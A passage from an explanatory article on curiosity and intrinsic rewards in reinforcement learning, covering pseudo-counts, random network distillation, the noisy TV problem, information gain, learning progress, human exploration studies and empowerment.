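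The formula fails if the model gives an image a lower probability after learning from it, because the pseudo-count is then negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the model must learn more slowly as its experience grows. A model that always learned at the same rate would keep adjusting to familiar images as if they were fairly new, so their pseudo-counts would level off and the bonus would never fade.

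Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking upward for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero at the first crossing and then rose roughly in line with the number of crossings. By the end, the chicken had been at the top 1,285 times and at its starting position about 140,000 times, and the pseudo-count was correctly higher for the starting position.

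The estimated counts were much too small, however, and the ratio between them was wrong. The count for crossings rose slightly while the chicken was standing still, because the two kinds of screen have a lot in common. How familiar a screen looks depends on which images the density model treats as similar, and Bellemare and colleagues left open how best to choose which images should count as similar.

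In the main experiments, the bonus was 0.05 / √(pseudo-count + 0.01). This gave a bonus of 0.5 for a completely new image and about 0.005 for an image with a pseudo-count of 100.

### Rewarding wrong predictions

Another approach is to reward surprise, as Schmidhuber did in his first curious agent, but this is difficult to do with images. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will be, so an agent that predicts pixels will never stop being rewarded for watching them, even though the leaves don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues wanted an agent that would be curious only about things it can control and things that can affect it, such as another vehicle.

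Their curiosity module works in four steps:

1. A neural network converts each image into a list of 288 numbers, or *features*.
2. An *inverse model* takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Its mistakes train both the inverse model and the network that produces the features. Moving leaves give no clue about the action, so the network has no incentive to represent them.
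3. A *forward model* takes the features of the current image and the action, and predicts the features of the next image.
4. The agent's curiosity reward is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted features and the actual ones.

With only two features, if the forward model predicts (1, 2) when the actual features are (1, 5), the squared distance is 9. If it later predicts (1, 4) in the same situation, the squared distance is 1, and the agent has much less reason to go back.

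Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, an environment based on the game Doom. The map had nine rooms, and the only reward was for finding a vest. When the best route to the vest was 270 steps, the curious agent learned to find it in every run, and an agent without curiosity never did. At 350 steps, the curious agent succeeded in two of three runs, and a version that predicted pixels never succeeded. Agents that received random numbers in place of the curiosity reward also failed, so extra reward alone did not explain the benefit.

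In another test, white noise filled 40 percent of the image. The agent with learned features still got a perfect score, while the agent that predicted pixels did much worse than before.

The module could also drive behavior without any reward from the game. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent crossed more than 30 percent of the first level and learned to dodge or kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest that it avoided dying because death confined it to a small part of the game that had stopped being interesting. It got stuck at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent had never seen anything beyond the pit, so it had no signal that there was more to find.

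The researchers moved an agent trained on the first level to the third and continued its training, but it reached a point it could not pass. It had already learned to predict everything before that point, so its curiosity reward almost disappeared and its behavior gradually deteriorated. The researchers compare this to boredom.

### Playing without a score

After the success in Mario, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested how far curiosity alone could take an agent. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, they trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal what the task is. In some games, an agent can get a high score just by learning to stay alive.

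The curious agents outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games when they used features from an inverse model, and in 70 percent when they used features from a network with fixed random weights. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the agents learned to hit bricks because this made the pattern of bricks more complicated. They learned not to lose because losing restored the familiar full wall. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the software running the game malfunctioned.

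These results probably overstate how useful curiosity would be elsewhere. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers lay out games to lead players from one new thing to the next, so points and novelty often go together. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents could do worse than random play.

### Imitating a random network

Prediction error is a good measure of novelty only when it comes from a lack of experience. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, a second paper from that year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) list three other sources of error. The outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or capacity to predict it, or training may fail to find the best model. They avoided the first two by having the agent predict something else, with a definite answer that a network can learn.

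Their method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The *target* network has random weights that never change, and it converts each image into a list of numbers. These numbers have no useful meaning, but the same image always produces the same list. The *predictor* network looks at the same image and learns to produce the same list as the target. The curiosity reward for an image x is the squared distance between the two lists:

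reward = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

The reward is small when the agent has seen many similar images, because the predictor has had practice with them. The predictor will probably be wrong about an image unlike any before it, which makes the reward large. Since the agent isn't predicting the future, randomness in the next event doesn't affect the error.

Burda and colleagues checked the idea on handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and a second digit in varying proportions. The more examples of the second digit a predictor had trained on, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit. The result also shows that, in practice, training does not teach the predictor to copy the target perfectly on every possible image, which would stop anything from ever looking new.

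A milder version of the problem does occur. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the bonus disappears over time as the predictor adapts, and that the method works only with a suitable initial random network. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) adds that the size of the bonus has no clear interpretation. A predictor's error depends on the details of its training, whereas a count is simply the number of visits, and a count of four earns exactly half the bonus of a count of one.

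Some theory now helps explain why the method works anyway. One standard way to measure uncertainty is to train many networks on the same data from different random starting points and see how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that, for idealized networks of infinite width, the expected error in random network distillation equals the variance of the predictions from such a group. In that limit, the bonus measures how much uncertainty remains given the agent's experience.

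Real networks are finite, and small design choices still matter. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that exploration was more reliable when the system used a variety of random networks instead of one, and when measures were taken to keep its exploring parts able to learn as the novelty signal changed.

Burda and colleagues also had to decide how to treat rewards when a game ends. They imagine a player attempting a difficult jump to reach what may be a secret room. If "game over" ended all her future curiosity reward, she would be too cautious to try, even though failing would only mean replaying a familiar beginning. They therefore let the curiosity reward continue from one game to the next. They count points only within a single game, because otherwise an agent could repeatedly collect an early reward, lose on purpose and start again. Their agent keeps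 two value estimates, one for points and one for curiosity, and adds them to choose its actions.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The most famous test of these methods was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in a maze of deadly traps. The first level has 24 rooms, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. When Bellemare and colleagues published their work in 2016, most agents had average scores close to zero. Their agent, which used pseudo-counts, learned to navigate 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points.

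Agents using random network distillation went further, finding more than half of the rooms without any reward from the game. One run found 21. With both points and curiosity as rewards, they averaged 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. As far as Burda and colleagues knew, no earlier method had beaten the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One long run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500.

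The benefit varied a lot between games. In Venture, the bonus raised the average score from 0 to 1,859, but in Pitfall the agent found no positive rewards with or without it, and in Solaris it made little difference.

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for the last room and give up the points for opening doors that are easier to reach. The bonus for doing this was too small to make up for those points, so the agent rarely saved the keys. Burda and colleagues concluded that their method handles short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level.

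The agent also took pointless risks. Once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. A reward for rarity gives an agent no reason to stop when it has nothing useful left to learn, and Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to get into.

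*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a method that overtook random network distillation without using curiosity rewards. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) refined it in *First return, then explore*. They argue that earlier agents lost track of promising places, or failed to get back to them because they kept trying random actions on the way. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached, grouping similar screens together. It repeatedly picks a place from the archive, returns there by restoring a saved copy of the game, and takes random actions to look for new places to add. An agent then learns to play from the best sequences of actions the search found.

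Ecoffet and colleagues compared the archive directly with a curiosity reward in a simulation where a robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf. An agent with a count-based bonus, which grouped similar situations in the same way as Go-Explore, never reached the goal in a billion frames. It received a bonus for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Go-Explore found solutions with a fiftieth as much experience. Keeping a record of what is new was clearly useful, but turning it into a reward was not the best way to use it. The search relied on saved copies of the simulation, which animals and robots in the real world don't have, but Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns to return to each place instead.

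Curiosity rewards remained useful in agents meant to play many games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari test. The agent's bonus multiplies novelty within the current game, which fades quickly, by a number from 1 to 5. That number depends on novelty over the agent's whole lifetime, measured by random network distillation.

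Agent57 learns 32 policies that give different weights to curiosity and to distant rewards. A separate mechanism favors whichever policies earn the most points, so the system can turn curiosity down when it doesn't help the score. In Ice Hockey, the agent using a strongly exploratory policy ignored the goal and moved around the rink looking for new arrangements of players, while with another policy it concentrated on scoring.

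*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents a later agent that also plays all 57 games. The table below gives average scores for Montezuma's Revenge. In the harder version of the test, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it chose, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a fixed sequence.

| Agent | Average score | Random repeats of actions |
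|---|---|---|
| No curiosity bonus (Burda and colleagues) | 2,497 | Yes |
| Bonus for errors in predicting the next image (Burda and colleagues) | 400 | Yes |
| Random network distillation (Burda and colleagues) | 8,152 | Yes |
| Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues) | 9,352 | No |
| *Human-level Atari 200x faster* | 12,437 | No |
| *Human-level Atari 200x faster* | 9,429 | Yes |
| Go-Explore (Ecoffet and colleagues) | 43,791 | Yes |
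| Go-Explore with extra information about the game (Ecoffet and colleagues) | 1,731,645 | Yes |

The extra information in the last row was the agent's position, room, level and keys. With it, Go-Explore beat the human world record of 1.2 million. The agents had very different amounts of training. Random network distillation used about 2 billion frames, the 2022 agent used 1 billion, and Go-Explore without extra information used 10 billion.

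An agent can score highly in this game without exploring thoroughly. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), whose method explores with a tree search guided by uncertainty, reports a previously undocumented bug. In one room, an agent that jumps from a rope onto the skull's platform while carrying a key loses the key but gains points. A new key eventually appears in the first room, so the agent can keep gaining points this way forever without leaving the level.

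### The noisy TV problem

An agent with a curiosity bonus got the lowest score in the table, below the agent without one. The cause was the noisy TV problem, in which some curious agents tend to stay with a source of endless randomness that they can't learn anything from.

An agent rewarded for surprise, a measure of prediction error, will seek out whatever is most random. Suppose a television has eight channels and a button that picks one at random. Even a perfect model can give each channel only a one-in-eight chance, so every press yields −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of surprise, however often the agent has pressed the button. A corridor that the agent has learned to predict yields none, so the agent should prefer the television.

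Burda and colleagues did not notice this behavior in the games of their large-scale study, so they built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms to produce it. The agent started in the room farthest from a goal worth 1 point. Without curiosity, it never found the goal. With a curiosity bonus, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning became much slower, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

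The television slowed agents with learned features as well as those with random ones. Pathak and colleagues' agent had succeeded despite white noise, but it could not affect that noise. In the maze, a change of picture is good evidence that the agent has just pressed the button. The inverse model has to identify the agent's actions, so its features probably include the picture on the screen. Learned features can therefore filter out what an agent does not influence, but not unpredictable changes that it causes itself.

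An agent can get stuck in the same way without a television. In Montezuma's Revenge, the lowest-scoring agent spent its time going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action, so near the boundary the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it into the other room. Because the two rooms look different, it kept making large errors. Random network distillation avoids this problem because its predictor only has to recognize each room, and both soon become familiar. The two agents were otherwise nearly identical, which is good evidence that the choice of what to predict made the difference.

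Random network distillation still rewards unfamiliar images. A television with eight fixed pictures should stop giving the agent much reward once the predictor has learned them all, but one that keeps showing new pictures could reward it for much longer. Visit counts have a similar weakness. Pathak and colleagues note that counting exact states does not help with noise, since a screen full of static practically never shows the same image twice. A pseudo-count would do better only if its density model treated all static as alike.

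*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes reliable exploration around such distractions as an open problem. Its solution, like Schmidhuber's 1991 design, rewards the agent for improving its predictions rather than for prediction errors.

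## Rewarding learning itself through information gain and learning progress

An agent soon has nothing left to learn from a television showing random images, so an agent rewarded for learning should eventually stop watching. One such reward is information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs.

These beliefs are probabilities. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, measure the change in them with a standard quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

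information gain = Σ new(h) × log₂(new(h) / old(h))

The sum runs over every hypothesis h the agent considers. Old(h) is the probability the agent gave h before the observation, and new(h) is the probability afterward. If the observation changes nothing, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the gain is 0. If it rules out one of two equally likely hypotheses, the gain is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

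Suppose an agent has a coin and considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Heads and tails are then equally likely on the first toss, so either result carries 1 bit of surprise. If the coin lands heads, the agent should find an always-heads coin twice as plausible as before, a fair coin exactly as plausible, and an always-tails coin impossible. Applied to the whole range of biases, the formula gives an information gain of about 0.28 bits, and tails would have given the same. The other 0.72 bits of surprise are due to chance.

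After 98 tosses, half of them heads, the agent is fairly sure that the coin is close to fair. The next toss still carries 1 bit of surprise, but its expected information about the bias is only about 0.007 bits. A reward for surprise is therefore as large as it was on the first toss, while a reward for information gain has fallen to about a fortieth of its first value.

An agent has to choose its actions before it sees the results, so it needs to estimate the gain in advance:

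expected information gain = uncertainty about the next observation − uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew how the world works

For the first toss, this is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. This quantity is also central to active inference, a theory that explains both perception and action as ways of reducing uncertainty. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes curiosity in these terms.

### Estimating information gain in large agents

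The coin has one unknown, so the calculation is easy. A neural network that predicts the motion of a simulated body can have thousands of adjustable weights, and no computer can track the probability of every combination. Counting visits is also impractical. Houthooft and colleagues give the example of a walking task in which 26 numbers describe the body and its actions. Even if the agent rounded each to one of ten values, its table of counts would need 10²⁶ entries.

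Their method, VIME, gives each weight in the predicting network a mean and a spread instead of a single value. A wide spread means that the agent is unsure what the weight should be. After each action, the agent works out how far the latest observation would shift the means and spreads, and the size of this shift is its estimate of the information gain. For a weight whose spread stays the same, the formula is simple:

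gain = (change in mean)² / (2 × spread²)

A change of 0.1 in a weight with a spread of 0.1 gives an information gain of 0.5 nats (about 0.72 bits). The same change in a weight with a spread of 1 gives only 0.005 nats, because the agent was less certain of that weight to begin with. The agent adds up the gains over all the weights, multiplies the total by a number that sets the strength of its curiosity, and adds the result to the extrinsic reward.

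Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated tasks that gave no reward until the agent succeeded, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley. An agent that explored by adding random noise to its actions almost never succeeded, and a bonus for prediction errors did not help much. With VIME, the agent reached the goal in most cases. But if the researchers set the curiosity too high, the agent explored at the expense of earning the reward.

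VIME divides each information gain by a typical gain from recent experience, so a typical step earns about the same bonus late in training as early on. The agent still prefers the steps that teach it most, but the total bonus doesn't necessarily shrink to zero, even though the theory suggests it would.

Another approach is to reward the agent for going where networks trained on the same data disagree. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, used five small networks. Each predicts the features of the next image, and the reward is the variance of their predictions:

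disagreement = sum of (prediction − average prediction)² / (number of models − 1)

If the five models predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for some feature, the average is 3 and the disagreement is 10/4 = 2.5. Now suppose the true value is either 0 or 6 with equal probability. With enough training, all five models will settle on the average, 3. Every prediction is still wrong by 3, so an agent rewarded for squared error would keep earning 9 each time. But the models now agree, so the reward for disagreement is 0.

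Sekar and colleagues show that disagreement approximates expected information gain if the models treat the amount of noise as the same everywhere. Total uncertainty then varies only with how far apart the predictions are. With this simplification, the agent is rewarded only for learning about averages, so it would have no reason to find out that one slot machine pays steadily and another erratically if both pay the same on average.

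Their agent, Plan2Explore, also looks ahead by simulating sequences of actions in its world model and picking those that should lead to the most disagreement. Most of the curious agents described so far find out how novel a place is only when they get there, and by the time they learn to go back, it is less novel. A version of Plan2Explore that could look only one step beyond its past experience did worse.

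Plan2Explore explored simulated bodies without any reward and was given the task only afterward. Across 20 tasks, it almost matched Dreamer, a similar agent that had received the task's reward all along. Learning without a task helped when the task changed. Dreamer had learned to make a simulated cheetah run forward, but its experience was little better than random exploration for making the cheetah run backward or flip, while Plan2Explore's model worked for all of these tasks.

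Researchers still build on these methods. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), which cites VIME and Plan2Explore, a robot uses a curiosity signal from its world model to collect experiences that improve its vision.

### From compression to learning progress

Schmidhuber's 1991 agent earned reward by improving its predictions. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) turned this idea into a general theory. An agent that predicts its observations well can store them in fewer bits, because it has to record only what it failed to predict. Its curiosity reward is the number of bits it saves by finding a better way to compress its past observations.

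For example, suppose a coin has landed heads 90 times in 100 tosses. An agent that treats the coin as fair needs 100 bits to store the results. Once it has learned the odds, an ideal code needs only about 47, so the agent is rewarded for saving about 53 bits. If the coin is fair, the record takes about 100 bits no matter how long the agent studies it, and the reward is zero. An agent in a dark room also gets no reward, because it can already predict the darkness perfectly. Discovering Newton's law of gravity would bring a large reward, because one short formula compresses the records of countless falling objects.

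What counts as noise depends on the learner. The digits of pi look random to a program that searches only for statistical patterns, although a short program can generate them. An agent with a weak compressor could therefore lose interest in something that would fascinate an agent with a better one.

Schmidhuber's algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. The agent stores everything it observes and does.
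2. It measures how many bits its current compressor needs for the whole record.
3. It trains the compressor on the record.
4. It measures how many bits the improved compressor needs for the same record.
5. It receives the difference as a reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm looks for actions that will lead to more.

The agent has to use the same record in both measurements. Otherwise, it could earn a reward just by moving somewhere easier to predict. But the record keeps growing, so the measurements take more and more computation. An agent that ran both measurements after each of its first 1,000 observations would process about a million stored observations in total. The reward can also arrive long after the actions that earned it, so the agent has trouble working out which actions to repeat. Schmidhuber listed the search for accurate measures that need less computation as future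 work.

Compression progress and information gain are closely related. Houthooft and colleagues show that if an agent updates its beliefs perfectly, the bits it saves equal the Kullback-Leibler divergence used to measure information gain, but with the old and new beliefs swapped. They found no significant difference between the two versions in their experiments.

Robots need something cheaper. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, warn that a robot rewarded for prediction errors might keep running into a wall at full speed, because it cannot predict how it will bounce. They proposed a reward for learning progress, which needs only a record of the robot's recent errors:

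learning progress = earlier average error − recent average error

This formula goes wrong if the robot alternates between activities. Suppose its average error is 0.9 when it tries to grip a toy and 0.2 when it follows a moving light with its camera. If it switches from the toy to the light, its error falls by 0.7 even though it has learned nothing. Practice with the toy might reduce the error only from 0.9 to 0.8. A robot that compared its errors from moment to moment would learn to keep switching. The solution is to compare errors only between similar situations, even when they are far apart in time.

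Oudeyer and colleagues tested their system with a robot on a baby's play mat, surrounded by objects it could learn to manipulate. The robot began with situations that were easy to learn, gradually moved to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing. No one had to arrange the lessons in order of difficulty, which is often a large part of the work of training a robot.

Learning progress is easier to compute but cruder. An agent cannot know how fast it will improve at something it has never tried, and a few lucky guesses at a random task can look like progress. *The Curious U* points out that researchers have not settled on a single formula. The formula above gives a negative reward when errors rise, so an agent would avoid an activity whose rules had just changed, even though it would have something new to learn there. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny,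 Girard and Khamassi, 2024) proposes rewarding the size of the change in error, whether the error rises or falls.

Unusually, the idea of learning progress began in AI and was later applied to the brain. *The Curious U* recounts that researchers first proposed it as a practical way to make artificial agents learn efficiently, and that Kaplan and Oudeyer later suggested that the human brain computes something similar.

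### Which signal do people follow?

In *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), 12 people searched for a goal by clicking through a network of ten pictures. They took 118 clicks on average to reach it for the first time, whereas random clicking would have taken about 10,000. A model based on novelty-seeking explained their choices best, but the pictures near the goal were also the ones they had seen least, so seeking novelty helped them find it.

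Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a larger network in which novelty could mislead people. It had 61 states, each shown as a picture. Three were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and each of the other 58 offered three buttons leading to further pictures. Participants knew the values of the goals, but not how the pictures were connected. They had to reach any goal five times.

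The route to a goal ran through six pictures. A wrong button at any of them led to one of two traps, from which participants had to return to the start of the route. At the fourth picture, another button led to a random one of 50 pictures, none of which was a goal. From each of these 50, one button always led back to the route, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random. This part of the network worked much like a television with a button that changes the channel.

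The route almost certainly led to the same goal every time, since the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. For each participant, the researchers randomly assigned this goal one of the three values. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 kept finding 2 francs, 19 found 3 and 17 found 4. The first two groups had a reason to look for a better goal, but the last group had already found the best one.

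During their first search, participants learned to avoid the traps but spent more and more time among the random pictures. After finding the goal, those who had received only 2 francs searched longest and spent the most time in the random part. Their searches were about as long in later rounds as in earlier ones, with no sign of giving up. Even in the 4-franc group, some people kept exploring the random part, although they had nothing more to gain.

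Most participants had learned much of the route. At the end, the researchers gave them a sheet of pictures and asked them to draw the connections. At least three-quarters correctly drew each link from the traps to the last picture before the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. The sheet also included one of the 50 random pictures, which 28 percent linked to the correct place on the route. Half of these people had never made that jump, so they had apparently understood how the random part worked.

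Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four models of the participants' choices. All four learned to seek money. Three also received an intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise or information gain, and the fourth explored only because it started with optimistic expectations about money.

The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model was the best for most people, and information gain came second. The novelty model was also the best in each of the three groups. It predicted more than 40 percent of choices in the first round and more than 60 percent in the last, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

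People seeking novelty would stay in the random part, which has so many pictures that each one remains rarer than those on the main route even as it becomes more familiar. Suppose someone has made 200 clicks, half of them in the random part. Each of the 50 random pictures has appeared about twice, so its novelty is log₂(200/2), or 6.6 bits. A picture on the main route that has appeared 15 times has a novelty of only 3.7 bits.

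Information gain from the random part should eventually fade, but perhaps slowly, because an agent that studied each of the 101 unpredictable buttons separately would need a long time to learn them all. This may be why the information gain model also reproduced some of the participants' behavior.

Modirshanechi and colleagues regard their models with an intrinsic reward, which have 27 adjustable parameters, more as summaries of the data than as theories of the mind. They say they cannot be confident that the novelty model reflects how people think. They also leave open whether people explore in the same way when they have no goal, or when exploring takes time or effort. Their conclusions depend on particular definitions of the three rewards, although they expect other common definitions to give the same result.

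There are other reasons for caution. The participants volunteered through a university's website, and the study was not preregistered. The researchers recruited 63 people but excluded two who did not finish and four who took more than three times as many actions as their group's average. They treated such long searches as a sign of inattention, but those four people could have been the most persistent explorers. The researchers also acknowledge that the 2-franc group's behavior was at least partly sensible. These people knew that better goals existed and could not rule out finding one beyond the random pictures.

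### Evidence for learning progress

Another experiment supports a different answer. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) had 382 people practice guessing which foods four families of cartoon monsters liked. The preferences of three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and those of the fourth were random. After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, participants made 250 more for whichever families they chose. They learned immediately whether each guess was right, and everyone received one dollar regardless of performance.

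Ten and colleagues modeled the appeal of each family as a weighted sum:

appeal = w₁ × recent percentage correct + w₂ × recent learning progress

For more than 70 percent of participants, this model fitted better than models with only one of the two terms. Of the people whose choices depended mostly on their progress, 64 percent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those drawn mainly to families they often got wrong. The second group spent more time on the random family, as the theory of learning progress predicts.

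But this does not show that most people seek progress. The average weight on learning progress was close to zero (0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, after normalization) and varied widely. Some people favored the families where they were improving, while others avoided them. The researchers did not assign anyone to a strategy, so the link with mastery is only a correlation, and people who learn quickly also have more progress to follow.

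People in this experiment could also get stuck on randomness. About half were told to learn as much as possible about all four families for a later test. They spent 37 percent of their guesses on the random family, where there was nothing to learn, compared with 23 percent for those who were free to do as they liked.

The two experiments do not really contradict each other, because their tasks differed in both feedback and the kind of randomness. Participants in the monster game were told after every guess whether they were right, so they could easily tell whether they were improving. Participants in the picture network got no feedback until they reached a goal, and to notice progress they would have had to keep track of their own predictions. The random monsters gave unpredictable answers but few new things to see, whereas the random part of the network held 50 pictures that participants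 had rarely seen, so novelty could attract people much more there.

Neither experiment compared the two favored explanations directly. Modirshanechi and colleagues treated learning progress as a form of information gain and did not test the formula Ten and colleagues used. Ten and colleagues found that progress still mattered when they added a measure of familiarity, but in their task familiarity only reflected a person's earlier choices, so it could not explain those choices.

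People may well use both learning progress and novelty to decide what to explore. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were learning faster there. They chose the next environment partly by how much progress they expected to make and partly by how novel it looked.

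### Whether to copy people

If people do explore by seeking novelty, a machine that copied them could be worse at learning than one that sought information gain, because it too would be drawn to random places with many unfamiliar sights. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the participants' behavior to endless scrolling on social media, where a user can always find another new video. Engineers designed information gain and learning progress partly to avoid this problem, without first finding out how people explore.

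Which intrinsic reward works best depends on the environment and on what the designer wants. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) simulated agents with six different intrinsic rewards in 135 kinds of artificial environment. On average, agents that sought information gain were best at discovering every state and at building an accurate model of the environment. But such agents get no more reward once they have learned everything, so they end up wandering at random. Agents that sought novelty were best at visiting all states evenly, because they kept returning to places they had neglected. This helped them find a reward that appeared late and without warning.

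The shape of the environment also mattered. Novelty was among the best rewards when the states formed a single line with many ways to fall back into a trap, much like the network in the 2021 experiment. When the path branched repeatedly, novelty was one of the worst rewards for discovering states and learning the connections. So if people seek novelty in one laboratory task and progress in another, they may be adapting to the task.

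An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result in every kind of environment and on every measure. A designer could therefore keep the useful part of human novelty seeking without relying on novelty alone.

However, the simulated agents had perfect memories and planned efficiently, unlike people. A person can track novelty in the 61-picture network with only one rough count for each picture. Calculating information gain in the most direct way requires an estimate for every combination of picture, button and result, or 58 × 3 × 61 = 10,614 numbers. Novelty may be a reasonable shortcut for a brain with limited memory, but a computer can easily store that many numbers, so it has less need of the shortcut.

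## Empowerment, a drive to keep options open

Empowerment, the last of the main candidates for an intrinsic reward, depends on what an agent can do, whereas novelty and information gain depend on what it has yet to see or learn. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) began by observing that animals, people and even states strive for positions that leave them many options. A high-status chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and a person with money can take up more activities. A companion paper, *Empowerment*, adds the example of the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players saw the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them.

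Klyubin and colleagues turned this idea into a number with the help of communication theory. A channel carries signals from a sender to a receiver, and its *capacity* is the most information it can reliably carry. Imagine an agent that tries to send a message to its future self using only its actions. The actions are the signal, the world is the channel, and whatever the agent perceives afterward is the message that arrives. If the agent can produce four outcomes that it can tell apart, it can send any of four messages, which is 2 bits. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

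empowerment = maximum of (uncertainty about the later perception − uncertainty that would remain if the actions were known)

The difference in parentheses is the *mutual information* between actions and perception. It resembles the formula for expected information gain, except that the second term in that formula assumes knowledge of how the world works. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions, including random mixtures. The agent doesn't have to behave in any of these ways, because empowerment measures only what the agent could do from its present position.

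### Counting outcomes

In a world without chance, an agent's actions determine what it will perceive, so its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Suppose an agent on a grid has five actions: four moves and staying put. On an open square, they lead to five different squares, so its empowerment over one step is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put, which leaves three outcomes, or about 1.58 bits. In a cell with walls on all four sides, every action has the same result, so empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

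Tools add to the count. Suppose the agent is in a closet of two squares, A and B, and a locked door beside B leads to a large open room. The agent stands on B and looks two steps ahead:

- With no key, it can end up on A or B, which gives 1 bit.
- If a key lies on A and the agent picks it up by stepping there, it can end up on B without the key, on A with it or on B with it. Three outcomes give 1.58 bits.
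- If the agent already holds the key, it can reach A, B, the first square past the door and the three squares around that one. Six outcomes give 2.58 bits.

The key is valuable even if the agent never opens the door.

Klyubin and colleagues found a similar effect with a box on an open grid. Over five steps, an agent far from the box can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. Near a box that it can push, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can reach about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. If the agent can't perceive the box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though it can still push the box.

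Chance reduces empowerment. If an agent uses a lever to set a lamp to red or green, and the lamp shows the chosen color 90 percent of the time, the agent has 0.53 bits of control over the color. At 50 percent, the lamp is as likely to show the wrong color as the right one, so the agent has no control.

This is why an agent gets no empowerment reward from a television it can't control. If the television shows one of eight pictures at random, the uncertainty about the next picture is 3 bits, and knowing the agent's actions doesn't reduce it. A button that switches to a random channel gives about 0.72 bits of empowerment, because the agent can at least choose between keeping the picture and changing it. A remote control with a working button for each channel gives the full 3 bits. A reward for surprise would reverse this order, because the agent can learn to predict what the remote control does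 but not the random pictures.

### Computing empowerment

When actions have uncertain results, the standard way to estimate empowerment is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by treating all sequences of actions as equally likely. It then compares the outcomes of each sequence with the average across all sequences, and gives more weight to sequences with distinctive outcomes. It repeats these two steps until the estimate settles.

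This works only in small worlds. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million sequences of ten. The number of states is a worse problem, since even a 20-by-20-pixel black-and-white image has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the enumeration with neural networks. One network proposes sequences of actions. Another, the decoder, looks at the situation before and after a sequence and guesses which actions came between, much like the inverse model in Pathak and colleagues' curious agent. If the guesses are good, the actions must have had distinctive effects:

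estimate = uncertainty about the actions + average of log₂(probability the decoder gives to the true actions)

For example, four equally likely sequences carry 2 bits of uncertainty. If the decoder always gives the true sequence a probability of one half, the second term is −1 and the estimate is 1 bit. A poor decoder makes the estimate too low, and the average estimate never exceeds the true value.

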